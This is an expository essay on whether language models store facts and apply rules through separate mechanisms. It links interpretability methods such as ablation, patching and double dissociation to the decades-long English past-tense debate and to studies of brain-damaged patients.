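# Do language models store facts and apply rules through separable routes?

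## What it would mean for facts and rules to have separate routes

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its correct answers are of two sorts. Some depend on the network having retained a particular item from its training text, such as the name of a capital city. Others follow from a general pattern, and the model can get them right even for cases that never occurred in training. It is an open question whether the two sorts of answer come from separate mechanisms or a single one. Psychologists and linguists have argued over the same question about the human mind since the 1980s, mostly using the English past tense as their example.

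An English speaker has to remember "went", because nothing about "go" predicts it. A speaker could either remember "walked" or build it by adding "-ed" to "walk", and hearing the word doesn't reveal which happened. *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (Berko, 1958) used invented words to tell the two apart. A child who knows that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may have memorised it, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the made-up noun "gutch" has to be applying a rule. Speakers who have never met the verb "wug" will likewise offer "wugged" as its past tense, an example that *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) uses in its review of the past-tense debate.

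A stored item is something that can't be worked out from a general pattern, such as "went" as the past tense of "go". A rule is a general pattern that gives the right answer for new cases, such as adding "-ed". A route is a mechanism that produces an answer from an input, and damage could in principle disable one route while leaving another working. In the dual-route theory, people retrieve irregular past tenses from memory and form regular ones with a separate rule mechanism. In the single-route theory, one network of associations of varying strength produces both.

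Language models offer close parallels. After "The capital of France is", a model produces "Paris", which it could not have worked out from any pattern in the names of countries. After the opening of a famous speech or a software licence, it may produce the rest word for word. Sums are like regular verbs, in that a correct answer could come from memory or from a rule. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a model could have stored every answer. There are about eight thousand trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a model that adds those reliably must be working out answers it has not stored, like the child who says "gutches".

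### Three kinds of stored item

"Went", "Paris" and a recited licence are all stored items, but they differ in ways that matter for any experiment.

The regular past-tense rule gives "goed" for "go", so whatever produces the exception "went" also has to suppress "goed". When it fails, the result is overregularisation, which is common in young children. Exceptions also come in families, like "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", so many of them are partly predictable. Kirov and Cotterell point out that one can redescribe any lookup as a rule with a very narrow condition, such as "if the verb is 'go', output 'went'". Whether something counts as a stored exception or a small rule therefore depends partly on how one describes it.

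A fact about the world has no such competitor, since no rule supplies a default capital for France. A fact can also be worded in many ways, unlike a verbatim passage, which is one exact string of words. A survey of memorisation, *SoK* (2023), treats this variety of wording as a mark of facts and ideas. A model that has learned a fact should be able to give it in answer to a question phrased in a new way.

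A model that memorises a text does not necessarily learn the facts in it. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about invented events and mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%. They continued the training of several open models on the mixture, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about the events. Documents in varied styles, such as news, blogs and encyclopedia entries, improved the answers most. Structured fact sheets improved them least, even though the models had memorised the sheets almost perfectly. There were only about a hundred sheets, and the models saw each one many more times than each of the other documents, so the experiment does not separate the effect of format from that of repetition. Accuracy also rose on questions about events held out of training, so some of the gain came from learning the style of the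 invented world.

Damage also separates memorised passages from facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a seven-billion-parameter model by deleting from certain weights the components that few inputs share. The edited model kept 3–16% of its original accuracy at reciting memorised passages, 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, 66–74% on arithmetic and 95–106% on logical reasoning. Arithmetic fared slightly worse than facts, although a simple division into storage and rules would predict the opposite. Testing only passages and logic would have suggested a clean split between memory and reasoning, which the results for facts and arithmetic contradict. Whether irregular verbs would behave like passages, like facts or like neither needs its own test.

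*SoK* notes that a model can hold an algorithm as a description, which it can write out in steps, or as a behaviour that it carries out internally. The textbook instructions for long addition could be just another memorised passage, so a model's explanation of how to add is weak evidence about how it adds.

### Three claims of rising strength

The statement that a model has separate routes can mean at least three things.

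The weakest claim is that the model behaves differently on stored and rule-governed items. For example, it might fail more often on rare facts than on common ones, while its accuracy at sums depends on the number of digits. Anyone can check this from inputs and outputs alone, but it does not show what mechanism produces the difference. Kirov and Cotterell trained a network that handles regular and irregular verbs, and said they could not tell whether it contained two separable paths. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised noisy training examples while still generalising correctly on clean ones, and found that the machinery for memorising and generalising overlapped heavily. The parts that produced the general answers appeared to be a subset of the parts that produced the memorised ones.

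A stronger claim is that some parts of the model matter more for stored items than for rules, or the reverse. Testing this requires intervening inside the network. If disabling a component lowers scores by 30 points on irregular verbs and 10 on regular ones, the component matters more for irregular verbs. This result is still compatible with the single-route theory, since a single mechanism can rely on one of its parts more for some verbs than for others.

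The strongest claim is that facts and rules have two separate mechanisms, and that either can be removed while the other remains. This resembles Sternberg's criterion for modules in experimental psychology, which Kersten (2016) reports in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*: modules are parts of a process that can each be modified without affecting the others. Kersten cautions that modules in this sense are operations that unfold over time and need not be in different places. The same caution applies to neural networks, so two routes through a language model could use the same components.

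### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. "The capital of France is" might become five tokens, and so five vectors. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and uses the last token's final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

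Each position has a running total that starts as the token's own vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving out some scaling steps, one layer does the following:

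- stream after attention = stream + output of the attention heads
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP

Because everything enters by addition, a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed to the final answer.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head can take information from the vector at "France" and add it to the vector at "is". One set of weights determines which positions the head takes information from, and another determines what information it transfers. Each layer has many heads working in parallel.

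An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second table. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, explains why many researchers compare this to a memory. Each neuron in the layer pairs a "key", the pattern it responds to, with a "value", the vector it adds when that pattern is present. A key that responds to "France" could be paired with a value that raises the probability of "Paris".

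Training determines what each component ends up doing, so the design alone does not show that MLP layers store facts and attention heads apply rules. Every token goes through both kinds of component in every layer, and a key can match a broad pattern as easily as a single name.

A model also contains two kinds of numbers. Training produces the weights, which are the same for every input. The model computes activations, such as the residual stream after "France", from each text. A stored item has to be in the weights unless the prompt contains it. If the prompt includes "Paris is the capital of France", a model can copy the answer, which is why researchers distinguish closed-book questions from open-book ones.

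### Probes, ablations, patches and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could record the activations for a thousand verbs, half of them irregular, and train a probe to distinguish them from the regular ones. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues stress this limit, which applies to every probing result.

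To get evidence about what a model uses, researchers interfere with it. In an ablation, they set a component's output to zero or to its average value, or delete some of the weights, and then measure which abilities get worse. Neuroscientists call comparable damage to a brain a lesion.

Activation patching is a more delicate intervention, because it replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of France is" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carried information about which country the prompt named. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) points out that the method picks up components that affect the output indirectly as well as directly. A large effect therefore does not mean that the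 component itself holds the answer.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test this by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a sparse set of attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, completes "The official language of France is" with "French". Circuit-finding therefore identifies what is sufficient for a behaviour, whereas ablation identifies what is necessary. Two behaviours can have different circuits that share many parts.

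### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is damage that impairs one ability and spares another. For example, an imaginary model scores 95% on both irregular verbs and invented ones. A researcher removes part A, restores it, and then removes part B. The scores in this table are made up.

| | Irregular verbs | Invented verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Part A removed | 40% | 94% |
| Part B removed | 93% | 35% |

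The top row alone is a single dissociation. It suggests separate routes, but irregular verbs may simply be harder, so that any damage to one shared mechanism affects them first. The bottom row makes the dissociation double and rules out difficulty as the explanation, because if irregular verbs always failed first, removing part B could not leave them intact while severely impairing the easier ability. If the scores had been 60% and 80% in the top row and 80% and 60% in the bottom row, they would support only the claim that each part matters more to one ability than to the other, since each removal would have harmed both.

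Single dissociations are much easier to find. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), setting a tiny share of a one-billion-parameter model's weights to zero stopped it from reproducing memorised sequences and left its prediction of other text intact. The reverse dissociation would require damage that leaves a model able to recite memorised passages but unable to predict ordinary prose. The overlap that *Reason to Rote* describes would make such damage impossible. If memorised answers rely on general mechanisms plus something extra, one can remove the extra part alone, but removing the general mechanisms would also remove the memorised answers.

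Whether researchers find separate routes also depends on whether they remove single neurons or combinations of neurons. If two neurons have activities a + b and a − b, removing either one damages both quantities, even though their sum depends only on a and their difference only on b. Removing these combinations would reveal a double dissociation that removing single neurons would miss. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, observed this in small recurrent networks that had learned eleven simple cognitive tasks. For two tasks with nothing in common, removing single neurons from one type of network gave a double-dissociation score of zero, while removing well-chosen combinations gave 0.47. Their evidence on language models is less direct. They checked which sentences lay close together to show that grammar and meaning occupy different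 combinations of the same neurons, but did not test what the model could still do after damage.

### Division by subject matter

Even a perfect double dissociation between facts and sums would not settle whether models store facts and apply rules through separate routes, because facts and sums also differ in subject matter. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that models divide by subject matter. They took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning, and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task in six large models. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, against 2.5% for tasks in other domains. These results don't show whether storing facts is separate from applying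 rules. A model organised this way could use one mechanism for everything within each domain, and an experiment that compared capital cities with long additions might still report two separable routes.

The remedy is to vary whether the model must have stored the answer while keeping the subject the same. The past tense works well for this, since "went" has to be memorized while "wugged," the past tense of an invented verb, can be formed by rule. Arithmetic offers a similar contrast, because a model could easily store the times tables but not the products of long numbers. Facts are harder to test this way because no rule gives the capital of an invented country. The nearest match is a question whose answer appears in the prompt, which the model can copy instead of recalling.

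## The 1986 past-tense network and the argument it started

Nobody says "goed" to a child, so a child who says it cannot be copying. For decades, linguists and psychologists took such errors, along with children's ability to inflect Berko's invented words, as strong evidence that children learn a rule. In 1986, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They built a small neural network that produced both regular and irregular past tenses through one set of connections. It made errors like "goed" as it learned, though nobody had written a rule into it. They compared its behavior to the shape of a honeycomb, which a rule can describe even though it arises from balls of wax pressing against each other.

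### How the network turned a stem into a past tense

The network had 460 input units, which represented the sounds of a verb's stem, and 460 output units, which represented the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, making 211,600 connections.

A word is an ordered string of sounds, but the network's input was an unordered set of units that were on or off. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore encoded the order by splitting each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. Giving each possible triple its own unit would have required about two billion connections, and the network would have treated similar sounds as unrelated. So they described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether it is voiced, and let each unit stand for a triple of features. One unit stood for "interrupted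 consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", which fits k-a-m and many other triples. Each triple of sounds switched on sixteen units. They also switched on most of the units for similar triples, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to verbs that sounded like it.

Each output unit switched on or off at random, with a probability that depended on its input:

- net input = sum of the weights from all active input units
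- probability of switching on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − threshold) / T))

T is a constant that controls how much chance enters the result.

During training, a program compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program added 1 to the weight from every active input unit and lowered the threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, the program did the reverse. It changed nothing when the unit was right. The procedure never used information about whether a verb was regular or irregular. Training on verbs like "help" and "walk" changed the same weights in the same direction, so the network learned to link unvoiced final consonants with an added "t" sound.

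### One set of weights for a rule and an exception

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the network's behaviour with a version small enough to check by hand. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. All 18 possible patterns follow the rule except 1-4-7, which stays the same.

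They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern. After 20 presentations of each, its output units were correct close to 90% of the time. Two examples were too few to show which was regular and which was the exception. They then trained the network on all 18 patterns. After ten passes, it produced 1-4-8 for the exception it had learned, because 17 of the 18 patterns pushed the weights towards swapping. After 40 passes, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500, it was right on nearly everything, because strong connections from units 1 and 4 to output unit 7 now outweighed the swap.

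Units 1 and 4 also take part in regular patterns such as 1-5-7, so training had to adjust other weights to keep those patterns correct. The exception has no weights to itself. Rumelhart and McClelland stated the single-route theory plainly when they drew the same conclusion about the verbs in the full network, whose weights "do not represent these items in any separable way".

### Results on 420 familiar verbs and 86 new ones

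Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on real verbs in two stages. The network first went through ten very common verbs ten times. Eight of these were irregular, including "go", "come" and "take". They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 another 190 times. They reasoned that children also start with the most common verbs, which are mostly irregular, before their vocabulary grows quickly.

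The network did well on the first ten verbs until training included the others. Then its performance dropped on the irregular verbs but not on the regular ones. For about twenty passes, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children's performance on irregular verbs often follows the same U-shaped course. Both the network and young children also regularised verbs like "blow" and "know" most, and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least.

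For the final test, Rumelhart and McClelland used 86 less common verbs that the network had never met. It got over 90% of the sound features right overall, and almost 85% for the irregular verbs. But chance performance on features is 50%, and a word can be wrong with most of its features right. A harder test let the network choose freely among strings of sounds. For the 72 new regular verbs, it gave:

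- only the correct past tense for 48
- the correct form and at least one wrong one for 12
- only wrong forms for 6
- no answer above the threshold for 6

Rumelhart and McClelland reported this as 60 correct out of the 66 verbs for which the network produced an answer. Their critics counted 24 failures out of 72. Both counts are accurate, but the second is closer to the standard for a speaker, who has to say exactly one word.

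The network regularised most of the new irregular verbs, giving "catched" and "digged". It also produced "wept" and "clung", each alongside a regularised form, by extending patterns from similar verbs it had learned.

### The objections of 1988

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince agreed that the network was an impressive demonstration but rejected it as an account of what English speakers know.

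They argued that the sound code was wrong for language. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes "albal" (straight) from "albalbal" (ramrod straight), but both contain the same set of triples, so the network represented them identically. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although languages often swap neighbouring sounds, as English did when "brid" became "bird". The code also made reversing a word as easy to learn as copying it, although no language forms words by reversal. Later networks dropped this code, but a more general complaint remained, which was that the network had nothing that stood for "the stem, whatever it is". It could only link particular sounds to other sounds, so a new verb with unfamiliar sounds might get no ending.

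Pinker and Prince blamed this for some of the odd outputs. The network produced no strong candidate for the past tense of "jump", "pump" or "soak". It gave "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and it doubled the ending on several verbs, as in "typeded". Rumelhart and McClelland had already pointed out that people are not perfect either, since the young children in Berko's study gave the regular form for only 51% of invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that such tasks underestimate children's ability, and that any adult can produce the past tense of "soak".

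Pinker and Prince's objection to the training schedule was more damaging, because it concerned the network's best-known success. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first stage and 80% of the second, and the errors began exactly at the change. Pinker and Prince checked the vocabularies of four children and found that regular verbs stayed close to half of the total, with no jump before the errors started. English plurals pose a further problem for the network's explanation. Nearly all nouns are regular from the start, yet a child named Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

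However, the U-shaped curve does not establish a separate rule mechanism. Pinker and Prince thought the most likely cause was that young children have not yet worked out that "went" is the past tense of "go", so they cannot yet learn any pattern that relates the two. A single network would face the same delay. Pinker and Prince also sketched a set of competing rules that gain strength with each example, and showed that it would overregularise much as the network did. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Kirov and Cotterell cite later work in which children switched back and forth between right and wrong forms of many irregular verbs, at different times for different verbs, with no single general decline.

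The last major objection concerned words that sound alike. In the past tense, "ring" becomes "rang", but "wring" becomes "wrung". An army "ringed" a city, and a baseball batter "flied out". A network that receives only the sound of a verb cannot distinguish verbs that sound alike, however well it is trained. Pinker and Prince explained "ringed" and "flied" by word structure. They argued that these verbs come from nouns, which have no irregular past tense to pass on.

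The single-route side replied that speakers also know what verbs mean, information that Rumelhart and McClelland had left out of their network for simplicity. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), cite experiments by Michael Ramscar with the invented verb "frink". People preferred "frank" as its past tense when the context suggested drinking, and shifted towards "frinked" when it suggested blinking. Whether they thought the verb came from a noun made no difference. These results show that meaning can affect the choice, but they don't explain one of the 1988 observations, that verbs like "take" and "go" keep their irregular past tense across dozens of unrelated meanings. A change of meaning alone is therefore usually not enough to produce a regular form.

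These objections were to a particular theory of how people form past tenses. In a letter answering questions about their paper, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks could not, in principle, learn the past-tense rule.

### Memory first, and the rule by default

Dual-route theory gives the two mechanisms an order of priority. To produce a past tense:

1. The speaker searches memory for a stored past tense of that verb.
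2. If the search finds one, such as "went", the speaker uses it, and the rule does not apply.
3. If the search finds nothing, the rule adds "-ed" to the verb, whatever it sounds like.

The second step, called blocking, follows a general principle in linguistics that a specific rule, past(go) = "went", overrides a general one, past(x) = x + "-ed". The third step makes "-ed" the default. In later versions of the theory, the search and the rule start at the same time, and a successful search stops the rule.

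Overregularisation follows without further assumptions. A child who has heard "held" only a few times may fail to retrieve it and apply the rule instead, producing "holded". Such errors should become rarer as the child hears the correct form more often, and should last longest for verbs the child seldom hears. The same reasoning applies to the history of English. Pinker and Prince note that the ten most common English verbs are all irregular, and that irregular verbs tend to become regular as they fall out of use.

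The theory also predicts that frequency should affect adults differently for regular and irregular verbs. Memory for a word improves with repetition, so people should find common irregular forms easier than rare ones. A rule can produce a form the speaker has never encountered, so the frequency of a regular past tense should make no difference. Psychologists call this pattern a frequency-by-regularity interaction.

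There is good evidence that people store irregular past tenses in memory and form regular ones by rule. Prasada, Pinker and Snyder reported in 1990 that people took longer to produce rare irregular past tenses than common ones, but that regular verbs showed no such difference. Pinker and Prince had noticed something similar in their own judgements. "Forgo" is a usable verb, but "forwent" sounds strange, as if the speaker had to know it separately. Rare regular verbs don't have this problem, and anyone comfortable with "eke out" is comfortable with "eked out".

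Some regular forms do show frequency effects. In rating studies, people's judgements of "dreamed", "dived", "blinked" and "glided" depended on how common those forms are. Dual-route theorists explain that people must store "dreamed" because it competes with "dreamt", and that "blinked" has to overcome interference from verbs like "drink". This is a reasonable account of those verbs, because theorists can work out from the theory in advance which regular forms should behave like stored ones. If they could declare any regular verb stored after seeing the data, no result could count against the prediction.

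### The same interaction from a single network

A single network produces the interaction too, and the probability formula above shows why. Suppose that two things add to the net input of the output units for the correct form. Practice on the verb itself contributes 1 if the verb is rare and 3 if it is common. Other verbs contribute 3 if they follow the same pattern, and −1 if they pull towards a different answer. With the threshold at 0 and T at 1, these made-up numbers give:

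| | From the verb itself | From other verbs | Net input | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare regular | 1 | 3 | 4 | 98% |
| Common regular | 3 | 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Rare irregular | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Common irregular | 3 | −1 | 2 | 88% |

Frequency adds the same amount to both kinds of verb, but it raises the irregular verb's chances by 38 percentage points and the regular verb's by less than 2, because the formula flattens out near 100%. Training has a similar effect. The weights change only after an error, and the network makes few errors on a regular verb once it has learned from neighbouring verbs, so extra practice on that verb changes little.

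The 1986 simulation did not test this properly, because it presented all the medium-frequency verbs equally often. The irregular verbs in its group of most common verbs were no easier than the others, partly because that group included "go", whose past tense has almost nothing in common with its stem.

The network still implies that frequency has a small effect on regular verbs, whereas the dual-route theory implies no effect for regular forms that people have not stored. But a very small effect is hard to distinguish from none. The interaction therefore cannot show that people use two mechanisms, only that they treat regular and irregular verbs differently, which is the weakest of the three claims in the previous section.

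### Patterns among the exceptions

Both theories also have to explain the families of irregular verbs, such as "sing" and "ring". Pinker and Prince could find no basic one-syllable verb ending in "-ing" that is regular. But rhyme does not reliably predict a verb's past tense. "Bring" becomes "brought" and "string" becomes "strung". "Blow", "grow" and "throw" are irregular, while "flow" and "glow" are regular.

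Pinker and Prince explained the families by how memory works. People remember similar items more easily than unrelated ones, so the irregular verbs that survived are common or belong to a family. People also extend these families, and may offer "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling". Pinker therefore came to describe the memory for irregular verbs as associative, with properties like those of a neural network. Both sides now explained irregular verbs with something like a network, but they still disagreed about whether regular verbs need anything else.

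McClelland and Patterson argued that irregular verbs are evidence against a separate rule mechanism. "Kept", for example, adds a "t" to "keep", as a regular verb would, and changes only the vowel. Of the 181 irregular verbs they counted, 59% have past tenses ending in "t" or "d", as regular ones do. In their view, all but four partly follow the regular pattern, if only by keeping the consonants of the stem. A single network can produce "kept" with the connections it uses for regular verbs plus a few adjustments, whereas in the dual-route theory memory has to supply the whole word.

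However, the resemblance between "kept" and regular past-tense forms may be left over from an earlier stage of English. Pinker and Prince had already said that irregular verbs show patterns partly because they descend from rules that English speakers no longer use. A child could memorise "kept" whole without knowing that history. The two accounts lead to different predictions about damage. If "kept" relies on the connections that add "-ed", losing those connections should harm "kept" more than "went".

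Regular verbs also form families of similar-sounding words. Prasada and Pinker tested people on ordinary-sounding invented verbs like "plip" and strange ones like "ploamph". People rated regular past tenses of the strange verbs lower, but Prasada and Pinker attributed this to the strangeness of the verbs themselves and subtracted it. McClelland and Patterson objected that the subtraction might have removed a real effect. They cited a study by Albright and Hayes, who avoided the problem by using only invented verbs that sounded like good English. Some resembled groups of real verbs that are reliably regular. For example, Albright and Hayes's collection has more than 300 verbs that end in an unvoiced fricative, such as "rush" and "laugh", and all of them are regular. People gave higher ratings to regular past tenses when the invented verb belonged to such a group, even after Albright and Hayes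 allowed for competition from irregular patterns.

This is strong evidence against one uniform rule that ignores how a verb sounds, but weaker evidence against rules in general, since Albright and Hayes explained their results with a model of many rules, each with its own reliability. McClelland and Patterson conceded that the behaviour of a model with graded rules and word-specific information could become indistinguishable from that of a network.

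### The German plural as a test of the default

English is an imperfect test case because its default past-tense pattern is also its most common one. Regular verbs make up 86% of the thousand most common verbs, so people might add "-ed" to a new verb because they have a default rule or because they have heard "-ed" so often.

German nouns seemed to distinguish between the two explanations. German has several plural endings, and only a small fraction of nouns take "-s". Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues argued in 1995 that speakers nevertheless use "-s" whenever memory fails to supply a plural, and listed 21 such circumstances, including surnames, foreign words and invented nouns. If they were right, a pattern could be the default without being common, and a network that favoured frequent patterns would choose the wrong ending.

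McClelland and Patterson disputed the facts, using a study by Hahn and Nakisa to show that German speakers do not use "-s" uniformly across these circumstances. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls named Ulrike can be "Ulriken". Only surnames took "-s" almost every time. Marcus and colleagues' own data also showed different rates for foreign words and for names, although memory should not supply a plural in either case. A default that varies with the type of noun looks more like a collection of learned tendencies than a single rule.

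Their argument weakens the German example but does not refute the general idea. Defenders of the dual-route theory also cited Hebrew, in which regular and irregular nouns can sound alike, so a network cannot easily assign the default to a distinct range of sounds. Hebrew speakers still extend the regular endings to unusual nouns.

### The state of the debate in 2002

By 2002 both sides had published summaries of their case. McClelland and Patterson took the dual-route theory to predict that children would acquire the rule suddenly, that speakers would apply it uniformly, and that brain damage could remove it alone. They argued that the evidence went against all three predictions. The evidence on the third comes mainly from patients with brain damage, whom the next section discusses.

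Marcus and colleagues reported that one child, Adam, went from using "-ed" in 0% of the places where English requires it to 100% in three months, around the time of his first overregularisation. McClelland and Patterson noted that the 100% came from eight observations. The same records could equally support a rise from 24% to 44% over six months, and a reanalysis of all three children in the study found gradual improvement. But gradual improvement is also compatible with a rule that children apply more and more reliably. The competing rules that Pinker and Prince sketched in 1988, for example, gained strength gradually.

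The dual-route side's best argument was that a single mechanism, a default that applies whenever memory fails, accounts for rare verbs, odd-sounding verbs, verbs made from nouns and children's errors. Defenders of this view complained that each new network was designed to reproduce just one of these findings, and that some networks assumed what they were supposed to explain. Several had one output unit for each type of past-tense change, so they only chose the type, and a separate process would have to copy the stem and attach the ending. McClelland and Patterson admitted that no complete network model existed yet, but added that rule-based models were also incomplete.

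Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the argument. They thought the 1986 network mattered more for its influence, because it turned researchers' attention to the statistical patterns in the language people hear.

### Modern networks on the same task

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder, a type of network developed for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and learns its own representation of each sound. It then produces the past tense one sound at a time, looking back at the input as needed, until it generates an end-of-word marker. Because it handles sequences directly, it can distinguish "albal" from "albalbal" and does not have to assemble a word from a loose collection of features.

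Networks of this design form past tenses almost perfectly, and Kirov and Cotterell concluded that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied. This success shows much more about what neural networks can learn than about how many routes they use. A network that handles both kinds of verb doesn't necessarily support single-route theory, because training could have produced two paths inside it. Kirov and Cotterell found the network's internal computations too opaque to tell whether it had.

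Matching people's responses proved harder than getting the right answers. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting points and compared its responses to Albright and Hayes's invented verbs with those of people. The agreement varied from one run to the next. Even when they pooled the runs, treating each as one participant, the networks matched people less closely than Albright and Hayes's older rule-based model did. Networks with the same design and training verbs had learned to generalise differently, so they may also differ in whether they use separate routes internally. A researcher who found two routes in one network would need to repeat the experiment on others.

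## Patients who lose one kind of verb, and damaged networks that do the same

If dual-route theory is right, brain damage should sometimes disable one mechanism and spare the other. In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues, including Pinker, reported that some patients had more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular verbs. This was hard to explain with the single-route theory, because the 1986 network sent every verb through the same connections and so had no part whose loss would mainly affect regular verbs.

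### Patients with opposite losses

Ullman and colleagues tested people with Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, and people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke or other brain injury. In non-fluent aphasia, which usually follows damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, speech is halting and lacks many word endings and small grammatical words. In fluent aphasia, which usually follows damage further back, sentences flow but carry little meaning.

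The patients completed pairs of sentences like "Today I dig a hole. Yesterday I ____ a hole." The main list had 20 regular and 20 irregular verbs, and there were also invented verbs such as "plag". The groups had different difficulties:

- FCL, a patient with non-fluent aphasia, got 69% of irregular verbs right, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones.
- JLU, a patient with fluent aphasia, got 63% of irregular verbs right and 90% of regular ones.
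- People with Alzheimer's disease made more errors on irregular verbs than on regular ones, saying "speaked" or "spak" for "spoke".
- People with Parkinson's disease did somewhat better on irregular verbs. Four of those with the most reduced movement took a second test with 21 verbs of each kind, and got 87% of the irregular verbs and 70% of the regular ones right.
- People with Huntington's disease often added "-ed" where it did not belong, as in "digged" and "lookeded".

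Dual-route theory easily explains FCL and JLU. On this account, FCL has lost most of the rule and so does worst on invented verbs, which cannot be in memory. JLU has lost many stored forms and still has the rule. But both patients had trouble with irregular verbs. FCL scored only six points higher on them than JLU, or about one verb on a list of 20. The patients differed much more on regular verbs, so FCL's injury can hardly be said to have spared the irregular ones.

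### Irregular verbs and the memory for facts

Ullman proposed that the two verb mechanisms belong to two general memory systems. Declarative memory, which holds facts and events, would also hold words, including irregular past tenses. Procedural memory, which holds skills that involve sequences, such as practised movements, would also hold the rules of grammar. Alzheimer's disease damages declarative memory, while Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases affect the learning and execution of movements. Ullman and colleagues also found that the Alzheimer's patients with the worst scores on non-verbal tests of declarative memory had the most trouble with irregular verbs.

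On this view, "went" is in the same store as "Paris". Miozzo and Gordon (2005), in *Facts, Events, and Inflection*, tested this idea with two patients. AW, aged 71, had had a stroke and struggled to find words. When she could not name a picture, she did no better than chance at choosing the word's first consonant from two options. VP, aged 86, had had a brain haemorrhage and may also have been developing dementia.

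| | AW | VP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the two most related words out of three | 212 of 214 | 184 of 214 |
| Recognising faces seen earlier | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Regular past tenses | 96% | 99% |
| Irregular past tenses | 71% | 97% |
| Regular plurals | 95% | 100% |
| Irregular plurals | 43% | 90% |

VP remembered almost none of the faces in the test, since her score was close to the 25 or so that guessing would give. Her knowledge of facts was also poor. She described a beaver as an animal that burrows and messes up the ground, whereas AW mentioned its flat tail and the "little bridge" it builds on a stream. But VP could produce the irregular plurals "criteria", "syllabi" and "alumni".

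Miozzo and Gordon concluded that AW had lost access to the sounds of words but kept their meanings. The experimenter supplied the word "walk", so AW only had to add the ending, but she had to retrieve "ate" from memory. She did better on irregular verbs with common stems, as one would expect if she was searching her memory. Under the dual-route theory, the rule should apply by default when the search for a stored form fails, but only 34% of AW's errors on irregular verbs were overregularisations like "speaked". Miozzo and Gordon inferred that she still had some information about which verbs were irregular.

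These two patients show a double dissociation between irregular forms and factual memory, but not between irregular forms and a rule, because neither lost the regular forms. They also weaken the evidence from Alzheimer's disease, which damages large areas of the brain and could harm two neighbouring systems at once. Ullman's theory can accommodate AW and VP if different parts of declarative memory hold the meanings and the sounds of words. But a theory that allows facts and irregular verbs to fail either together or separately gains little support from either result. AW's regular forms are also harder to reconcile with the theory, because they were as good as those of healthy people her age even though her stroke had damaged the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that Ullman associates with the rule. However, her scan does not show how much of the basal ganglia still worked.

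So people can lose one kind of stored item and keep another, much as the language model that Merullo and colleagues edited lost its memorised passages but kept most of its facts.

### A single network with two parts to damage

In 1999 Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built a network with more than one part to damage. One group of units represented the sounds of a verb as heard, and another represented the sounds to be spoken. A third group, which they called semantic, had one unit for each verb and an extra unit for "past tense". As McClelland and Patterson describe it, the network learned several tasks:

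1. Given the sounds of a verb, switch on its unit, and the past-tense unit if appropriate.
2. Given the sounds of a verb, repeat them.
3. Given a verb's unit, produce its sounds.
4. Given the past-tense unit and either a verb's sounds or its unit, produce the past tense.

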